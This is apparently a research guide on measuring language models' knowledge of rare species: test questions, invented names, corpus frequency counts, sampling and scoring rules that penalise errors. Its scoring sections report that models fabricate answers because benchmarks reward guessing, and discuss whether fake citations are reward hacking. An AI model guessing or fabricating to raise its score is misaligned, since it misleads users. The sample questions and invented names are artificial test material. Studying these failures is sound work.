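| 1. Which family does it belong to? | Erythrobacteraceae | Yes, if it knows the genus |
| 2. In which city did researchers collect the type strain? | Xiamen | Yes |
| 3. What material did the type strain come from? | Tidal-flat sediment | Partly |
| 4. Who described the species, and when? | Liu and colleagues, 2022 | Only as a rough guess |
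| 5. Can it grow without added salt? | Yes | No |
| 6. What is the type strain's designation? | 1XM1-15A | No |

The second question is the easiest to answer without knowing the species, because the name contains clues. The Latin ending *-ensis* means "from", and other bacteria share the epithet *xiamenensis*, such as *Thalassospira xiamenensis*, which is listed in OBIS, a database of ocean life. The genus name also suggests China, because it honours the Chinese biologist Qipeng Yuan, according to LPSN's *Genus Qipengyuania*.

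The third question is harder, but a well-informed guess would often be right, because Xiamen is on the coast, most known *Qipengyuania* species come from marine environments, and at least ten of the 15 new species came from tidal-flat sediment. On the fourth question, a model might answer "Liu" by confusing the species with *Thalassospira xiamenensis*, which a different team headed by a Liu named in 2007. The marker should therefore require both the surname and the year.

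The salt question is the best of the six because the bacterium's name doesn't reveal the answer and most of its close relatives need at least a little salt. The type strain's designation is equally hard to guess, but it is a laboratory code, so a model that fails to recall it may still know what the bacterium is and where it lives.

A nomenclatural record contains mostly facts that a model could guess from the name. To ask about a species' biology, researchers have to use the original descriptions or a trait database such as BacDive, which collects the characteristics of bacteria.

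### Separating knowledge from guesses

One remedy is to choose species whose names don't reveal the answer. *Qipengyuania psychrotolerans* also came from Xiamen, but its epithet means "tolerating cold", so asking which city it came from is a hard test, whereas a model can read the answer in the name *Q. xiamenensis*. A program could help automate this choice by dropping any question whose answer appears in LPSN's etymology field.

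Another option is to compare the model with a guessing baseline, a simple rule that uses no data on the particular species. For each species, the rule gives the most common answer among the other members of its genus. A second version also uses the meaning of the Latin name, so it answers "spherical" for *Q. sphaerica* and "orange" for *Q. aurantiaca*. The table shows the results of both versions for 12 of the species that Liu and colleagues described.

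| Trait | Correct guesses from the genus | Correct guesses from genus and epithet |
|---|---|---|
| Gram stain (a standard test of the cell wall) | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Cell shape | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Colony colour | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Growth without added salt | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

A model that scored 90% on cell shape here would have shown only that it knew the genus and some Latin. Testing the exceptions to the rule separately is also useful. Four of the 12 species, including *Q. xiamenensis*, can grow without added salt, and a model that identified these four would probably not be guessing.

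Language models seem to guess a species' traits from its genus. When Münch and colleagues checked a sample of new trait assignments against the literature, the errors were mostly in traits such as cell shape, where models overgeneralise from related species. One Claude model also assigned *Brucella cytisi* to biosafety level 3, a containment class for dangerous microbes, although the species belongs in level 1. Taxonomists had recently moved it into *Brucella*, a genus that includes serious pathogens.

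Researchers can also pair each real name with an invented one in the same genus. They might pair *Q. xiamenensis* with *Qipengyuania quanzhouensis*, after Quanzhou, another port in the same province, if nobody has published that name. Both names suggest a marine bacterium from Fujian. If the model describes each as a yellow bacterium from the mudflats of its city, its correct description of the real species is probably also a guess. One pair proves little, but over many pairs the difference between the answers shows how much the model knows beyond the clues in the names.

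### Ways of asking

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark. Sun and colleagues offered four options and took the wrong ones from groups closely related to the right one. Their yes-or-no questions used both random groups and close relatives as false answers. Replacing "a type of" with "a kind of" or "a sort of" gave similar results.

Wrong options taken from closely related groups make a question harder, but taxonomists are also likely to have placed the organism in one of those groups before. For example, Sphingomonadaceae would be a difficult wrong option for the family of *Q. xiamenensis* because it is in the same order as the correct family. But GBIF's *Qipengyuania Feng et al., 2015*, an entry in the old GBIF backbone, puts the genus in Sphingomonadaceae. The question would then have two defensible answers, so a program that picks wrong options should first exclude any group where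 another checklist places the organism.

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options will be right a quarter of the time. Multiple-choice questions also give a model no chance to invent an answer, and they let it abstain only if the options allow it. Sun and colleagues included "I don't know" in their yes-or-no questions but not in their multiple-choice template.

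An open question, such as "Which family does *Q. xiamenensis* belong to?", is harder to answer correctly by guessing, and it lets the model make up an answer or abstain. The answers are also harder to mark, because the model may reply with an old name, a misspelling or a whole paragraph.

The question "Does this species exist?" doesn't imply that the species is real. The six main models that Jung and Gonen tested treated non-existent things as real in about 16% of answers to this kind of question, compared with 33% when the question asked what the thing meant. But a model needs very little knowledge to answer "yes". It may do so because the name looks like Latin, and a model that always says "yes" gets every real species right. The question is therefore useful only if the test also includes plenty of invented names.

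The request "Tell me about this species" is closest to what an ordinary user might type. Bang and colleagues used ten wordings of this request, some of which stated what the subject was, such as an animal or a plant. Another language model then judged whether each answer treated the subject as real, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. This format works well for invented names, because any description of them is fabricated. With real species, somebody has to check every statement, and many will be true of the whole genus, not just the species.

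In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked models to rate their own knowledge of a species as limited, moderate or extensive. These ratings are easy to process, but they measure only what a model claims to know. The first template had no option for declining, the second added "NA", and the third also defined each label. One small Llama model claimed to know 98% of the invented names with the first template, 97.5% with the second and 74% with the third. Defining the labels apparently affected that model more than adding the option to decline.

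### Making invented names

The easiest method is to swap the genus names and epithets of real species, as Bang and colleagues did, but the new pairs may not agree grammatically. The ending of an epithet often depends on the genus, which is why the epithet in BioSino's *Tenacibaculum xiamenense Li et al. 2013* ends in *-ense*. Attaching *xiamenense* to *Qipengyuania* would produce a grammatical error that a model could detect.

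Swapping can also recreate an old name. *Qipengyuania flava* used to be *Erythrobacter flavus*. If a program combined *Erythrobacter* with *flava*, an exact-match search might find nothing, even though the name is only a misspelling of a real synonym. The risk is greatest among close relatives, because taxonomists often move species between neighbouring genera.

Münch and colleagues made 50 names by each of four recipes:

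- **A real genus with a new epithet**, such as *Escherichia phantasmus*. This suits paired tests, because the model has the same information about the genus in both cases. Questions about the family should be left out, since the family of *Escherichia* is a reasonable answer even for a species that doesn't exist.
- **A new genus with a real epithet**, such as *Temporibacter coli*. This removes any knowledge of the genus and leaves only the clue in the epithet.
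- **Wholly new Latin**, such as *Solispira lumina*. This tests whether a model will accept something merely because it sounds scientific. Some results are less convincing than others: *Corpus magnum* is just Latin for "large body".
- **Two English words**, such as "Amber Field". These are a check that the model is paying attention, and few readers would take them for species.

The last recipe supplies a quarter of the 200 names, so a model's average over all of them probably makes it look more careful than it would on realistic names alone. The results for each recipe are more informative.

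Jung and Gonen made new terms by joining pieces of existing words, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". Two people then rated the invented terms and rare real ones for plausibility, and the ratings showed no significant difference between the two sets. Researchers who invent species names could use the same check, preferably with raters who know some taxonomy.

Asking a language model to invent the names is riskier. Bang and colleagues found that models often recognised businesses and products they had made up themselves, so the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them.

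### Checking that nobody has published the name

Bang and colleagues searched for their swapped species names only in ITIS, which they describe as having over 145,000 records. ITIS itself reports far more names, so they may have searched only part of it. Münch and colleagues report that the names they used were absent from NCBI Taxonomy, LPSN, the culture collection ATCC and every other recognised database.

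A thorough search has to include synonyms and names without formal standing. LPSN's *Species "Pseudomonas methanica"* describes a name that microbiologists used in 1949 and 1956 but never validly published. The search should also allow for different Latin endings and small spelling differences.

Jung and Gonen searched text instead of databases. They discarded any candidate that occurred even once in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They tried four capitalization patterns but no other variations, so the same search for species would miss abbreviations such as "*Q. xiamenensis*" and alternative spellings. The collection also ends in 2023, and a real species with four Google results could easily be absent from it. A text search can therefore catch names that the databases lack, but it cannot replace the databases.

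An invented name can also become real. An experimenter inventing a believable *Qipengyuania* species in 2024 might well have chosen the name *flavescens*, Latin for "yellowish", since many of these bacteria are yellow. In 2025 taxonomists published *Qipengyuania flavescens* in LPSN as the name of a species from seawater. Researchers should therefore repeat the searches before each round of testing and record the date. One real name left by mistake in a set of 200 could add half a percentage point to a model's false acceptance rate. This matters most when models do well, and the best model that Münch and colleagues tested had a rate of only 0.5%.

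### Which answers to accept

*Altererythrobacter oceanensis* and *Qipengyuania oceanensis* have the same type strain, so a grader should accept either name unless the question asks for the current one. If it does, the grader can record the old name as outdated rather than wrong.

Questions about synonyms with different type strains are harder to mark. Taxonomists recently decided that *Qipengyuania aerophila* belongs to the same species as *Q. pacifica*, but LPSN had not adopted the change by July 2025. Sometimes the accepted name depends on a wider decision about classification. LPSN lists *Chryseomonas psychrotolerans* as correct only for those who treat it as a separate species and *Chryseomonas* as a separate genus. In both cases, the fairest rule is to accept every name that a current checklist or recent publication supports, or to drop the question.

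A grader should tolerate some spelling differences and treat *flavus* and *flava* as the same epithet. But if it allowed any three letters to differ, it would also accept *Q. xiapuensis* for *Q. xiamenensis*, which is a different species. A safe rule is to accept a misspelling only when it is not itself a listed name. The answer key may also contain misspellings. The original description of *Q. psychrotolerans* gives its place of origin as "Xianmen", so a program that copied this into the key would mark "Xiamen" wrong.

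Changes in classification affect even the highest groups. GBIF's old entry puts *Qipengyuania* in the phylum Proteobacteria, while the 2025 article uses the newer name Pseudomonadota. A marker should accept both, since they name the same phylum. The GBIF entry gives the family as Sphingomonadaceae, but it cites the article that introduced the genus, and that article's title places it in Erythrobacteraceae, a separate family. The GBIF field looks out of date, so it would be reasonable to accept only Erythrobacteraceae.

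Authors and years need similar checks. An archived LPSN page credits *Qipengyuania* to "Wu et al. 2015", whereas the current records have "Feng et al. 2015". JBrowse's genome viewer labels *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* "1XM1-15A 2021". The year is presumably that of the genome assembly, but a poorly written program could record it as the year the name was published.

Accepting more answers as correct makes a guess more likely to be marked right. Researchers should mark the guessing baseline by the same rules as the model, or they will mistake the effect of lenient marking for knowledge.

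## How can the rarity of a species name be measured?

To test whether a language model knows less about obscure species, researchers need a measure of obscurity. The ideal measure is how often the species' name appears in the model's training data. Most companies keep that data secret, so researchers use proxies such as the number of Google hits, Wikipedia page views or scientific papers.

### Rare in nature and rare in text

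Only a few thousand black rhinoceroses survive in the wild, but the animal is famous. *Quantifying research interests in 7,521 mammalian species with h-index* cites it as an example of the "charismatic" large mammals that people prefer to study and conserve. Many microbes are abundant but little studied. According to *The Prevalence of Species and Strains in the Human Microbiome*, 64 of the 100 most abundant species in its samples from the human body had 100 or fewer papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. The same search found 292,086 papers on *Escherichia coli*, although the American Society for Microbiology's *What is a Model Organism?* (2025) notes that it usually makes up only a small part of the human microbiome.

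A species' rarity in nature still has some influence on how much people write about it. In *Drivers of species knowledge across the tree of life*, Mammola, Adamo and colleagues (2023) counted the papers on each of 3,019 randomly sampled species of animals, plants and fungi. Widespread species tended to have more papers, as did large ones and those with an English common name. Species on the IUCN Red List also had more papers than unlisted species, whether or not they were threatened. Assessors need data before they can list a species, so a Red List entry is a sign that the species has already been written about. A test that takes its "rare" species from the Red List will therefore include many well-documented ones.

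### Counting names in training text

A few developers publish their training data. The OLMo 2 models, for example, trained on an open corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, and the Pythia models on a smaller collection called the Pile. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for such corpora that counts how often an exact string appears in less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a researcher could look up every species name in the Catalogue of Life's base release in about 12 hours.

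A two-word Latin name is close to unique and stays the same in every language, so an exact search for it is nearly as good as a count of every mention of the species. *Data mining in conservation research using Latin and vernacular species names* (Jarić, Courchamp and colleagues, 2016) explains that this isn't true of common names, which people also give to sports teams, companies and military equipment. People's names take much more work than Latin names. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software that decides which person, place or thing each mention refers to, and it needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

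Even an exact search can miss some occurrences of a species name. Infini-gram compares tokens rather than letters, and *Counting Clues* (2025) warns that capital letters and a leading space can change the result. The same name may therefore have different counts after a space, at the start of a line and after the symbol that marks italics. Researchers should search for each form and add up the counts.

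A count of zero needs particular care because a broken search also returns nothing. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the corpus and discarded the batch if the search missed it. A search for species names could use *Escherichia coli* for the same check. Nik Khah also notes that a count of exact matches is a minimum, since a misplaced line break can hide a match.

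If a model's training data is secret, researchers can count names in an open corpus instead, but the evidence on whether different corpora give similar counts is mixed. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between them (1 would mean the same order). Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences from six classic novels appeared in the OLMo 2 corpus and the Pile, and found a correlation of only 0.15. The trivia questions ranged widely in how famous their subjects were, whereas most of the sentences had similar, fairly low counts. Counts from two corpora will probably match on whether a species is famous or obscure, but they may differ on whether it has five mentions or fifty.

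Rough counts can still be useful for other companies' models. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the OLMo 2 corpus to decide when Llama, Qwen and GPT models should look something up, for instance when a question involved rarely mentioned things. This raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. The results were similar with any threshold from 1,000 to 10 million mentions, which supports using broad categories of frequency rather than precise counts.

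### Synonyms, abbreviations and bare lists

A search for the accepted name misses any text that uses only a synonym. Guala (2016), in *The Importance of Species Name Synonyms in Literature Searches*, searched for 67,187 species that had synonyms in ITIS, first by accepted name alone and then with the synonyms. Among species with any papers in Scopus, a large index of scientific literature, adding synonyms found more papers for 38% of the animals, 41% of the plants and 88% of the bacteria. The total number of papers rose by 19% for animals, 17% for plants and 32% for bacteria.

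An error of that size hardly matters if researchers only want to know whether a species has tens or thousands of mentions, but it can matter a great deal for a recently renamed species, because nearly all the text about it may use the old name. The search doesn't need every synonym. For two mussels with about 300 synonyms each, Guala found all the papers about them in Scopus by using the valid name plus at most one synonym.

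Common names cause a larger undercount, mostly for famous animals. Jarić and colleagues searched for 80 birds of prey, carnivores, primates and marine mammals. On average, the Latin name produced only 4% as many newspaper results as the common name. But the two kinds of search ranked the species similarly, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 for web pages. A count of Latin names will therefore make the platypus look much less famous than it is, but should still place it far above an obscure beetle, which probably has no common name.

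Biologists also abbreviate the genus after the first mention, so an article may contain *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* once and *Q. xiamenensis* fifty times. Searching for abbreviations brings in other organisms, since a name like *E. coli* can also mean *Entamoeba coli*, a gut amoeba. Counting documents instead of mentions is safer, because a document that uses the short form usually gives the full name somewhere.

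Bare lists of names inflate the count. A model might encounter a moss's name in dozens of copies of a checklist without learning where the moss grows. Counting only documents that contain both the name and the answer solves this problem. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject no longer correlated with accuracy.

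A document can mention both things without connecting them. In a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter rule that both must appear in the same sentence. That rule would miss many facts about species, since a description may give the name in its title and the habitat several paragraphs later.

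The question determines which documents are relevant. A checklist arranged by family shows which family a moss belongs to, but not where it grows. A species can therefore be well documented for one question and almost undocumented for another.

### Proxies from outside the training data

| Proxy | What it measures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Count in an open training corpus | Text that at least one model trained on | Other models trained on different text |
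| Web search hits | Pages that a search engine reports | The numbers are estimates, and search engines restrict automated searches |
| Wikipedia page views | Public interest | One short article can have many readers |
| Number of papers | Scientific attention | About half of all species score zero |
| GBIF or iNaturalist observations | Recorded sightings and specimens | Depends on how easy a species is to find and identify |
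| Wikidata statements | Length of a database record | Bulk imports can lengthen the record without adding any text |

Search hits cover more kinds of writing than the other outside proxies, and Münch and colleagues used them to check models' ratings of their own knowledge. But Guala found in 2016 that Google and Bing no longer allowed automated searches on the scale of that study. For a sample of a few hundred species, someone could run the searches by hand on a single day and record the date.

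The number of papers does predict what models can recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and estimated each topic's frequency from the number of works in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Thirty-seven of the models gave better references for topics with more works, and the median rank correlation was 0.55.

Paper counts are much less useful for obscure species. Mammola and colleagues found no papers in the Web of Science for 52% of their sample, while *Ginkgo biloba* had 7,280. Every described species has at least one publication, the one that named it, so these zeros partly reflect the limits of the index and of a search that started in 1945. Paper counts for bacteria are similarly lopsided. The American Society for Microbiology reports a count by Paul Jensen in which nearly 74% of more than 43,000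 species did not appear in the title or abstract of any PubMed article, and ten species accounted for half of all the articles.

Wikipedia page views distinguish better between obscure species. Only about 6% of the species that Mammola and colleagues sampled had no views between 2016 and 2021, and the median was 266. However, vertebrates tended to have more views than their number of papers would predict, and most other groups had fewer. A researcher who matched birds with fungi by page views might therefore choose birds with much less scientific literature than the fungi. Page views are easy to collect on a large scale, and *A season for all things* examines seasonal patterns in them for 31,751 species in 245 languages. Those patterns are a good reason to total views over whole years.

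Observation counts are the proxy most likely to reflect how rare a species is in nature rather than how rare its name is in text. *Taxonomic Reasoning for Rare Arthropods* (Lesperance, Ratnasingham and Taylor, 2025) tested whether models could identify insects, spiders and their relatives from photographs. In one dataset, "rare" meant fewer than 6,699 observations on iNaturalist, a website where the public records wildlife. In another, it meant listed as near threatened, threatened or extinct in the wild on the Red List. An insect with 6,000 observations is hardly obscure, and neither definition measures how much text exists about a species.

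*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio et al., 2026) measures rarity by the number of statements about an item in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. It sets a separate cut-off for each category, such as artists, because some categories have longer records than others. Separate cut-offs would be misleading for groups of species, because a "rare" mammal could easily have more written about it than a "common" moss. Comparing the two would then confuse the effect of how much is written about a species with the effect of its taxonomic group.

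Counting a name's mentions in an open corpus is the best main measure of its rarity, because models learn from that kind of text. Page views or paper counts are a useful check. If a species has thousands of corpus mentions but no papers and almost no page views, the mentions may come from copied lists.

### Does frequency predict recall?

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two early families of open models, on trivia questions and counted the documents in the models' training data that were relevant to each question. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. People who could consult Wikipedia did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not simply harder.

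The researchers also trained a new model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The documents therefore probably caused the better recall, rather than being more common for easy facts.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with ten newer or better-documented models, including OLMo 2. They asked for the same fact under different names, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", and counted each name separately. Accuracy rose both with the frequency of the name in the question and with the total frequency of all names for the same entity. When the question used the standard name, the total still predicted accuracy after the researchers allowed for the frequency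 of that name, but the name's frequency generally did not predict accuracy after they allowed for the total. This is a reason to include a species' synonyms and common names in the count, while also recording a separate count for the name in the question.

It is less clear whether this applies to the rarest names. Nishida and colleagues left out names they could not find in the corpus, which removed about 86% of their questions. For OLMo 2, they also searched only a tenth of the documents. A species mentioned in four documents has a 66% chance of being absent from such a sample, so a study of rarely mentioned species has to search the whole corpus.

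*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all mentions of certain subjects from a model's Persian training text, so the model could answer Persian questions about them only from what it had learned in English. Its accuracy was close to the experiment's baseline for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and reached 46% to 51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. Recall within one language may need fewer mentions, so 1,000 isn't a general threshold.

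Frequency only partly explains what models know. Smith and colleagues found that model size accounted for 42% of the variation in the quality of references across 16 models, and topic frequency for a further 18%. *LMEnt* (2025) followed one model through training and found that frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also matter.

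A model can also use the frequency of a name to guess an answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to appear more often in the OLMo 2 corpus, so a model can often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the more familiar name. The same method could work for species, because researchers publish more papers about larger and more widespread ones. Questions such as "Which of these two animals is larger?" are therefore unsuitable for comparing knowledge of famous and obscure species.

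### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample would consist mostly of species that little has been written about and might contain no famous ones. It is better to count how often each name appears first, and then draw equal numbers of species from different levels of frequency.

The first step is to choose a checklist and remove everything except accepted names of living species. Mammola and colleagues did this with the old GBIF backbone, but 129 of the 3,019 names they drew were still synonyms, doubtful names or fossils, which specialists then had to correct by hand. A researcher should plan for a similar check and keep some spare names.

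Next, the researcher counts the documents that mention each species, including those that use its main synonyms, and sorts the species into logarithmic bands, such as 0, 1–9, 10–99, 100–999, 1,000–9,999 and 10,000 or more. Bands of equal width would put almost every species into the lowest one. The zero band should stay separate because it mixes species that are absent from the corpus with species that the search missed.

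Within each band, the researcher draws equal numbers of animals, plants, fungi and bacteria. Otherwise the lower bands might consist largely of insects and the top band of mammals and crop plants, and a difference between bands could be due to the type of organism rather than the rarity of the name. Some bands may have too few species from a group, such as fungi with more than 10,000 documents. The researcher should then report the smaller number rather than fill the gap with another group.

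Large orders can also dominate within a group. Mammola and colleagues sampled 0.2% of the species in most orders but took no more than 60 from any order. A sample like this is good for comparing bands, but a model's average score on it does not represent all species. Estimating the share of all species a model knows requires weighting each combination of band and group by the number of species it contains.

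The last restriction limits the number of species per genus, ideally to one, because a model's answers about closely related species are not independent. Smith and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, which came from repeated tests of the same models and topics.

A standard formula gives the number of independent names to which a sample is equivalent. It divides the number of names by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of species sampled from each genus and *ρ* measures how similar the model's results are within a genus, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, a sample of 400 names is equivalent to about 73 independent names with ten species per genus, or about 267 with two.

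### How many names per band?

Kandpal and colleagues did not plot results for bands with fewer than 500 questions. The number needed in each band depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. The table gives the usual 95% margin of error for independent names, in percentage points.

| Names per band | Margin if the model gets 50% right | Margin if it gets 10% right |
|---|---|---|
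| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±4.2 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±1.3 |

The margin of error for a difference between two bands is about 1.4 times the margin for a single band. With 400 names in each band, a drop from 50% to 40% would exceed this margin, but a drop from 50% to 45% could be due to chance.

A reasonable design would have 100 names for each combination of the six bands and four groups, or 2,400 in total. Each band would then have 400 names and a margin of error of about five percentage points. For a single combination, such as fungi with 10 to 99 documents, the margin would be about ten points. Reducing that to five would require 9,600 names in total. The databases can easily supply that many, though specialists would have to check the entries.

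The simple margins don't work for very low rates, such as a careful model's false acceptance rate. The best model that Münch and colleagues tested accepted one of 200 invented names (0.5%), but its true rate on similar names could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%. Even if a model accepted none of the 200, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. To rule out a rate above 0.3%, a model would have to reject all of about 1,000 invented names.

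## How should answers, refusals and fabrications be scored?

A scoring rule sets the value of a correct answer, an error and an abstention, and two reasonable rules can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Errors and abstentions both score zero, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's accuracy but can't lower it. For example, a model that can't recall when a botanist named some moss might still score by answering "1851" instead of "I don't know".

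OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors.

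The same thing can happen with species. Suppose a test has equal numbers of famous, less familiar and obscure species, and a model's chances of answering correctly are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. If it answers every question, its accuracy is (0.95 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.55. If it answers only for famous species, its accuracy is 0.95/3 = 0.32. Accuracy therefore favours answering everything, even though 90% of the answers about obscure species would be wrong.

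Counting only attempted questions would create the opposite problem. The cautious model would score 0.95, but a model that answered one easy question correctly and abstained on the rest would score a perfect 1.

### The answering threshold

A better rule deducts points for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and stating it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The cost is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. (Their preprint prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

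If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering is better than abstaining when this score is above zero. Multiplying it by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than *t*.

The model that answers everything gets 55% of the questions right and 45% wrong, so with *t* = 0.75 its average score is 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.80. With the same threshold, the model that answers only about famous species scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 on those and zero on the other two bands, so its average is 0.27. The table gives the average scores for other thresholds.

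| Which questions the model answers | *t* = 0 (accuracy) | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −3.50 |
| Famous and less familiar species | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.83 |
| Famous species only | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right threshold depends on the use. Someone filling in a trait database would want a high one, because a false entry might go unnoticed for years. A naturalist who plans to check every suggestion could accept a much lower one. Researchers can publish the numbers of correct answers, errors and abstentions in each frequency band, so that readers can calculate the score for whatever threshold they choose.

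Some studies use different scales for the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − *t* for a correct answer and deducts *t* for an error, which turns the −0.80 above into −0.20. Another scale gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and nothing for an error, which turns the same −0.80 into 0.55. All three scales favour the same behaviour, but readers cannot compare their scores directly.

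### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues also offer a theory of why models guess. It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns. But no pattern predicts a person's birthday or a laboratory's code for a bacterial strain, such as 1XM1-15A for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*, so a model can know such facts only if it has seen them.

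Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting a mixture of true statements and random false ones. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. A model that cannot separate the two must give some false statements a substantial probability, so it will sometimes write them. Apart from some correction terms, the rate at which it writes false statements is at least twice its error rate at sorting.

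For arbitrary facts, the theory predicts the error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. It builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on the population frequencies of species. If 20 of the 100 beetles in a trap belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next beetle will belong to a species not yet caught is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

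The prediction depends on several conditions, including that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur. *Innovation* (2026), which restates an earlier version of the theorem, also lists a "Regular Facts" assumption that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Species names often break this assumption. For example, the name *xiamenensis* makes Xiamen a far better guess for the place of origin than any other city. The theory therefore fits strain codes better than places of origin.

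The predicted minimum error rate is also uninformative for questions with very few possible answers, because one of its correction terms is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers. A Gram stain is usually either positive or negative, which leaves one wrong answer, so the term equals 2 and the predicted minimum falls below zero.

Finally, the prediction applies when questions about each species are as frequent as that species is in the training text. A test with equal numbers of species in each frequency band asks about obscure species far more often, so its error rate could be much higher than predicted.

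### Why the guessing continues

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so abstaining was never the best choice, however unsure the model was. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

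They conclude that the main benchmarks need to penalise errors, because a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh main benchmarks that don't. If they are right, a species test with a good scoring rule can measure guessing but will do little to reduce it unless developers compete on the results.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) argues that better incentives can't solve hallucination because it is an inevitable consequence of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It cites a proof that no computable model can match every computable truth. Kalai and colleagues counter that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be much less useful than a language model. The proof shows that no model can know everything,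 but a model can still abstain when asked about a species it doesn't know.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to training on human preferences as another possible cause, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. This would also encourage false answers, but changing the benchmarks wouldn't fix it.

Whether a model fabricates because training rewarded it or because it lacks the facts is the hardest part to test. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two causes by asking three open model families, at four stages of training, about well-known, obscure and nonexistent publications. For obscure publications, the share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% at the final stage.

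Part of this rise occurred because the models rarely cited anything at first. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure publications, where an honest model would have to admit ignorance, but it rose about as fast for famous ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, because the models may just have become better at following instructions to supply sources. Proving it would require changing the rewards during training.

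### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when unsure, but does not help it estimate how likely it is to be right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether 12 versions of small open models would follow the rule when the prompt stated it. With *t* = 0.75, all 12 scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

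The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more.

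A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Moon found such inconsistencies on up to 40% of questions, depending on the model. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that Kalai and co-authors tested four frontier models with stated thresholds in 2026, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At 0.75 and 0.9, however, the models still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

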